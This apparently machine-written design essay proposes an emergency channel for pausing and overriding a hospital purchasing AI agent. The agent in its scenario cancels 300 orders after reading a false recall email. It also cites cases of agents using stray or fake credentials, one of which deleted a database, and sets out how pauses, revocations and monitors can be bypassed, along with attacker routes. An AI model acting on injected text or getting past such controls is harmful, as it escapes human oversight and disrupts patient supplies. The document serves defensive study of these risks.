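At 02:30 the supplier's night desk reports the cancellations. The team's duty officer rings both managers, gets no answer, and at 02:36 sends the emergency desk a signed request to pause the agent. The signature shows only that the sender has the officer's security key, so the desk rings the control room on the number in the agreement and asks one of the officer's colleagues to read back a code from the request.

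At 02:40 the key holders receive the request, with the exact command and the reason for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who see only "allow this action?" can't tell what authority they are granting. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes using a hash of the tool and its settings to tie each approval to one command, so nobody can reuse it for another. The duty pharmacist approves the request, which is enough for a pause, and at 02:42 the gate stops passing on the agent's actions.

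The pause takes effect at the gate because the stop functions built into agent software can let actions through. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents. None reliably held back every action after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. Five let a person approve an action before it happens, but in all five, another action started at the same time could go ahead while the first awaited approval. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, although in more realistic tasks the models avoided the problem by making changes one at a time. Provided that no action could bypass it, an external gate blocked every violation, and it added about a millisecond per action.

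The emergency desk must also withdraw any approval requests the agent left open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a case in which clicking "Allow" after a stop still runs the action. Without this step, the purchasing manager could wake at 06:00, approve an old request and so cancel another order.

The desk's software alerts both managers, all five key holders and an independent monitor. The monitor is a security company whose only power over the channel is to end a permission early. Before anyone changes anything else, the software copies the agent's conversation, memory, settings, queued tasks and logs to storage that nobody can alter.

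Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a broader response. They would revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, disable tools and restrict data all at once, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. That suits an agent under an attacker's control, but at 02:42 nobody knows whether an attacker controls this one. Blocking the ordering system's connections as well as the agent's would also stop the 04:00 orders.

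### Getting the orders back

By 02:42 the agent has already cancelled all 300 orders. The pause stops it from cancelling them again once someone has reinstated them.

The duty officer asks to read the last 24 hours of the log, and two key holders approve. The officer sees that the cancellations began after the agent read an email about a product recall. The pharmacist rings the manufacturer's emergency line, where staff know of no recall. The team then asks to reinstate the orders, and the third approval arrives at 03:10.

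The new permission works on the ordering system without going through the agent, which still has the email in its memory. The orders are back by 03:20. At 04:00 the ordering system sends the routine orders from the group's approved fallback list, and at 05:00 the suppliers load their lorries.

The team's permission expires at 03:40, but the agent stays paused until the hospital group restarts it. At 07:30 the purchasing manager and the duty officer sign a handover listing what the team did and what is left to do. The group removes the email from the agent's memory, issues new keys and restarts the agent. By the end of the next working day, the manager compares the log with the permissions the key holders approved.

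### A digital delegation of authority

The permission to reinstate the orders is a scoped credential, a digital key that allows only named actions on named systems and expires at a set time. The credential can follow the wildfire agencies' one-page letter quite closely.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | A unique number that works for one emergency only |
| From | The hospital group, under its agreement with the regional team |
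| To | The duty officer, identified by their security key |
| Approvals | Signatures of the pharmacist, the IT security officer and the neighbouring group's duty manager |
| Reason | Orders cancelled because of a false recall notice |
| System | The group's ordering system |
| Power | "Reinstate order" and nothing else |
| Limits | Up to 300 orders that the agent cancelled that night, with the same quantity, price and delivery address |
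| Start and end | 03:10 to 03:40 |
| Accountability | To the purchasing manager |
| Early withdrawal | An address where services check that the credential is still valid |
| Records | The addresses of the hosting company's log and the monitor's copy |
| Seal | The emergency desk's digital signature over all the other fields |

Unlike the fire letter, the credential has a list of permitted commands and an end time.

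Several of these fields come from research on delegating tasks to agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token signed by the person delegating the task. The token refers to separate tokens for the person and the agent, and can include limits, an expiry time, an address for revocation and another for logs. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins and permissions. The paper presents a framework with worked examples but doesn't report on a system in use.

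*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends naming both the delegator and the delegate, instead of letting an agent impersonate its user. But *AI Identity* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegation that a service could verify. The group and its hosting company would therefore need to agree on their own format, and the gate would have to check it for any service that couldn't do so itself.

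### How much proof for each power?

Every override request needs a signature and a call-back. Any further checks depend on how much harm an impostor could do with the requested power and whether anyone could undo the harm. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses the same two criteria, impact and reversibility, to decide which of an agent's own actions need a person's approval.

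| Power | Approvals from five key holders | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | 1 | The group can end the pause at any time |
| Block "cancel order" | 1 | The agent's other tools keep working |
| Read the logs | 2 | Last 24 hours only, with passwords hidden |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | 2 | This agent only |
| Reinstate cancelled orders | 3, from at least two organisations | One key holder checks the reason independently |
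| Direct new purchases | 3, at least two from the hospital group | A live call with the director on call, a spending cap and a 30-minute limit |
| Restart the agent | Not available to responders | The hospital group does this itself |

Reading the logs needs more proof than a pause because a thief could copy secrets unnoticed.

### One approval or three?

Suppose each of the five key holders has a 2% chance of compromise in a year and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, and that these chances are independent. If *x* is the chance for one holder, the chance that it happens to at least *k* of the five is

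*P*(*k*) = Σ *C*(5, *i*) × *x*ⁱ × (1 − *x*)⁵⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from *i* = *k* to 5.

*C*(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five. Setting *x* to 2% gives the chance that a thief collects enough approvals, and setting it to 90% gives the chance that enough holders answer.

To compare the options, let *A* again be the harm from admitting an impostor and *R* the harm from refusing a genuine responder. With one real emergency a year, and a thief who uses the stolen approvals once, the expected yearly loss is

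(chance of compromise × *A*) + (chance that too few holders answer × *R*).

The last two columns use assumed values of $50,000 for *R* and, for *A*, $500 for a false pause and $1 million for control of purchasing. The figure for a false pause is low because the fallback list keeps basic supplies coming.

| Approvals needed | Chance of compromise | Chance that enough holders answer | Yearly loss, pausing | Yearly loss, directing |
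|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99.999% | $49 | $96,080 |
| 2 | 0.38% | 99.95% | $25 | $3,865 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 99.1% | $428 | $506 |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 91.9% | $4,073 | $4,074 |

One approval is the better choice for a pause. A second would save $24 a year, but if it took five minutes to arrive, an agent cancelling an order every two seconds could cancel another 150 orders. For directing purchases, three approvals give the lowest loss.

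The dollar amounts are invented, and the best number of approvals depends on them. If failing to help in a real emergency cost $500,000, two approvals would be slightly better than three for directing purchases. The risk of theft should be lower than the table shows, because besides the approvals, a thief would need a responder's security key and a way past the call-back.

### When the key holders share a system

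The table is far too optimistic if the key holders depend on the same system. Suppose all five sign in through one identity provider, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over. The chance of compromise with three approvals is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078 ≈ 1.01%,

which is about 130 times higher than before. The expected loss from directing purchases rises from $506 to about $10,500. Requiring all five approvals would barely help, because the attacker would have all five.

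A shared phone system reduces availability in a similar way. If it is down 2% of the time, the chance of reaching three holders falls from 99.1% to 97.2%, and the chance of reaching even one can't exceed 98%. A cyberattack on the hospital group might both cause the emergency and take down the phones.

Key holders with separate phones can still be vulnerable to the same trick. Bistolfi and colleagues cite a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that involved a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone. Key holders should therefore approve with security keys rather than codes sent by text message.

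Any system that key holders share should serve fewer of them than the number of approvals needed. When three approvals are needed, each identity provider can serve at most two holders, so five holders need at least three providers. The group should also check who keeps the list of registered security keys, because an administrator who could replace three entries could approve an override without stealing any keys.

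### Keep the override key away from the agent

The agent must never hold the emergency desk's override key or be able to read it. If the agent could use the key, it could lift its own pause, and anyone who planted instructions in an email it read could get it to do so. Even if the agent could only read the key, the key could end up in its logs or on the model provider's servers.

Telling the agent not to use the key is not enough. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports an experiment in which fake credentials were left where hostile agents would find them. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, used the fake key it found there, and lost its access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also found its key in an unrelated file.

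The override key therefore has to be on a machine that the agent's account can't reach. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, forbids any set-up in which an agent's own credentials are enough to approve a high-risk change. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) prevents agents from even starting a request that needs several approvers. In the hospital case, this would also stop the agent from flooding the key holders with requests.

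### Revoking the agent's credentials

A pause at the gate can't stop actions that don't go through it. If the agent has its own passwords, or if someone has copied them, the group has to revoke them at every service that accepts them, including the ordering system, email, the stock database and suppliers' websites.

Revocation can be slow because many services accept a token, a temporary digital pass, after checking its signature themselves, without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes this gap in Microsoft's identity service. Ordinary tokens there last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

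Microsoft has a faster method that notifies some services when it revokes access, but warns that the notification may take up to 15 minutes. In that time, an agent cancelling an order every two seconds could cancel 450, more than were due that morning. Tokens under this method can also last up to 28 hours, so a service that missed the notification might accept a revoked token for the rest of the day.

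Even a confirmed revocation may not have taken effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways that decided whether to let calls through, and two receivers that each passed revocations to four of them. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 calls still took effect. This share follows from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

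Liu and colleagues also tested this on a live agent running an older, small model. When the revocation reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 145 changes to files and databases. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls.

The emergency desk should count a credential as revoked only after every service has confirmed the revocation and a harmless test call with the old credential has failed. Even then, work that the agent has already handed over may continue, such as tasks it passed to other companies' agents through A2A, a common standard for communication between agents. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A has no command to cancel every task at once and does not guarantee that a request to cancel a single task will succeed.

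*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a more honest way to report whether an agent has been stopped. The result can be that the agent's authority has ended, that it has not, or that there is too little evidence to tell. The method gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but the tests did not use real outside services. If one supplier's website fails to confirm the revocation, the desk should report that the agent may still be active there, so that someone can call the supplier.

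Credentials that need constant renewal avoid part of this problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design in which a sub-agent's credential lapses unless its parent keeps proving it is still running. The desk could cut off the sub-agents by stopping the parent, but a network fault would also cut them off.

### The closest existing design

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a gate much like the one in this design. The agent has no credentials that can change anything. For each action, the broker checks a signed certificate and creates a temporary credential that covers only that action. An administrator can withdraw all unused certificates at once by raising a counter, because the broker refuses any certificate with a lower number.

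He and Yu, who designed the broker, tested it on AWS and on Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. They ran 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of attack or fault, and the broker blocked every unauthorised action. After the counter went up, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. The purchasing agent could cancel two or three orders in that time. The broker added about 28 milliseconds to a typical action on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, which is negligible for buying supplies.

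A credential that the broker has already created still works until it expires, after 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS. If the broker loses contact with the counter, it refuses all requests after about five seconds. This is safe when an agent is out of control, but an attacker could stop the hospitals' purchasing by cutting that connection.

The broker's emergency path for human operators is much less developed. An operator signs an override request, and the broker checks the signature, checks the request against a separate emergency policy, carries out the command, sends an alert and records the override. One signature may be enough, since the paper doesn't require several approvals. The security proof excludes this path and the experiments didn't test it, so although both are good evidence that the broker can keep an agent within its limits, they don't show that it can keep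 an impostor out of the emergency path.

### How would an attacker get in?

An impostor who stole a duty officer's security key would still have to get past the call-back, so it would be easier to deceive the real officer. An attacker could pose as the supplier's night desk and report cancellations that never happened, and the officer would then send a genuine request. That request would pass both the signature check and the call-back, because they verify who is asking, not whether the story is true. The group can accept that risk for a pause. Before anyone reinstates orders, a key holder has to check the facts separately, as the pharmacist did by phoning the manufacturer. An attacker who had also taken over the manufacturer's phone line could still succeed.

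Three corrupt key holders could approve anything on the list. Requiring approvals from two organisations makes this harder, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. An administrator at the hosting company is a bigger threat, because someone who controls the gate might be able to send commands without any approvals. The ordering system should therefore check the key holders' signatures itself instead of relying on the gate. The ordering system's own administrators could still get around this check, but they can already change orders without the override channel.

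An attacker who captured the monitor could suppress its alerts or end a genuine permission when the team most needs it. The managers and key holders get their alerts directly from the desk, so suppressing the monitor's alerts wouldn't hide an override. Ending a permission must also leave the agent paused, or the attacker could use the monitor to restart it. The attacker could still delay the team by ending each new permission. The group could remove the monitor's power with three approvals, but that takes time, and corrupt key holders might want to do it too.

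False alarms could wear down the key holders. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". The desk can limit each responder to one open request and require a second approval after two false pauses in a week. But an attacker could then slow down the next genuine pause by sending two false ones first.

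If too few key holders answer, the team can still pause the agent with one approval, and routine orders will go out from the fallback list. AWS advises companies to keep both staff and fallback systems for essential work while their agents are offline. The hospital group could have pharmacists phone suppliers to reinstate the most urgent orders. They could probably reinstate the order for dialysis fluid before 05:00, but not all 300 orders.

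A key left active is the easiest of these failures to overlook, because nothing goes wrong until somebody steals it. Each service should check the expiry time itself, and the desk should try every credential once after it expires. The responders' security keys need an end date too. If the agreement expires every year, an officer who leaves the team can't still make requests more than a year after leaving. Until the renewal date, the group depends on the team to report departures.

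### A drill for people as well as software

Testing the software alone would miss many of these problems. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an override gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the test used randomly generated approvals, so it couldn't show whether a person would approve the right requests.

AWS recommends talking through emergency procedures every three months and practising them twice a year, away from the live system. The hospital group could run a copy of its purchasing agent with invented suppliers and have it start cancelling orders one night without telling the key holders in advance. Some of the override requests should come from real duty officers and others from testers posing as them.

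| Problem | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Send requests with a borrowed security key and a persuasive story | The share of false requests that succeed, for each power |
| Collusion | Have a hosting administrator send a command without approvals | Whether the ordering system refuses it, and who notices |
| Captured monitor | Silence the monitor, then have it end a genuine permission | Whether the agent stays paused, and the extra delay |
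| False alarms | Send false requests for a week before a genuine one | How much more slowly key holders answer the genuine one |
| Unreachable quorum | Contact all five key holders at once, without warning | How many answer within ten minutes |
| Key left active | Try each credential after it expires, at every service | How many services still accept it |

The testers should also count the orders the agent cancels after the duty officer's first call, because a screen could show "paused" at 02:42 while cancellations are still reaching suppliers at 02:50.

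Measuring availability takes fairly little effort. If the group contacted all five holders twice a month, it would have 120 results after a year, enough to estimate each call's chance of success to within about five percentage points. Under the 90% assumption, fewer than three holders would answer in only about one round in 117. The chance of that happening twice in the year's 24 rounds through bad luck alone is about 2%, so if it did happen, the holders would probably be less reachable than the group thought or share a cause of failure.

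Security takes much longer to measure. If testers posed as a duty officer 20 times and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 2% would take about 150 failed attempts in a row, and by then the key holders would probably have learned to recognise the testers.
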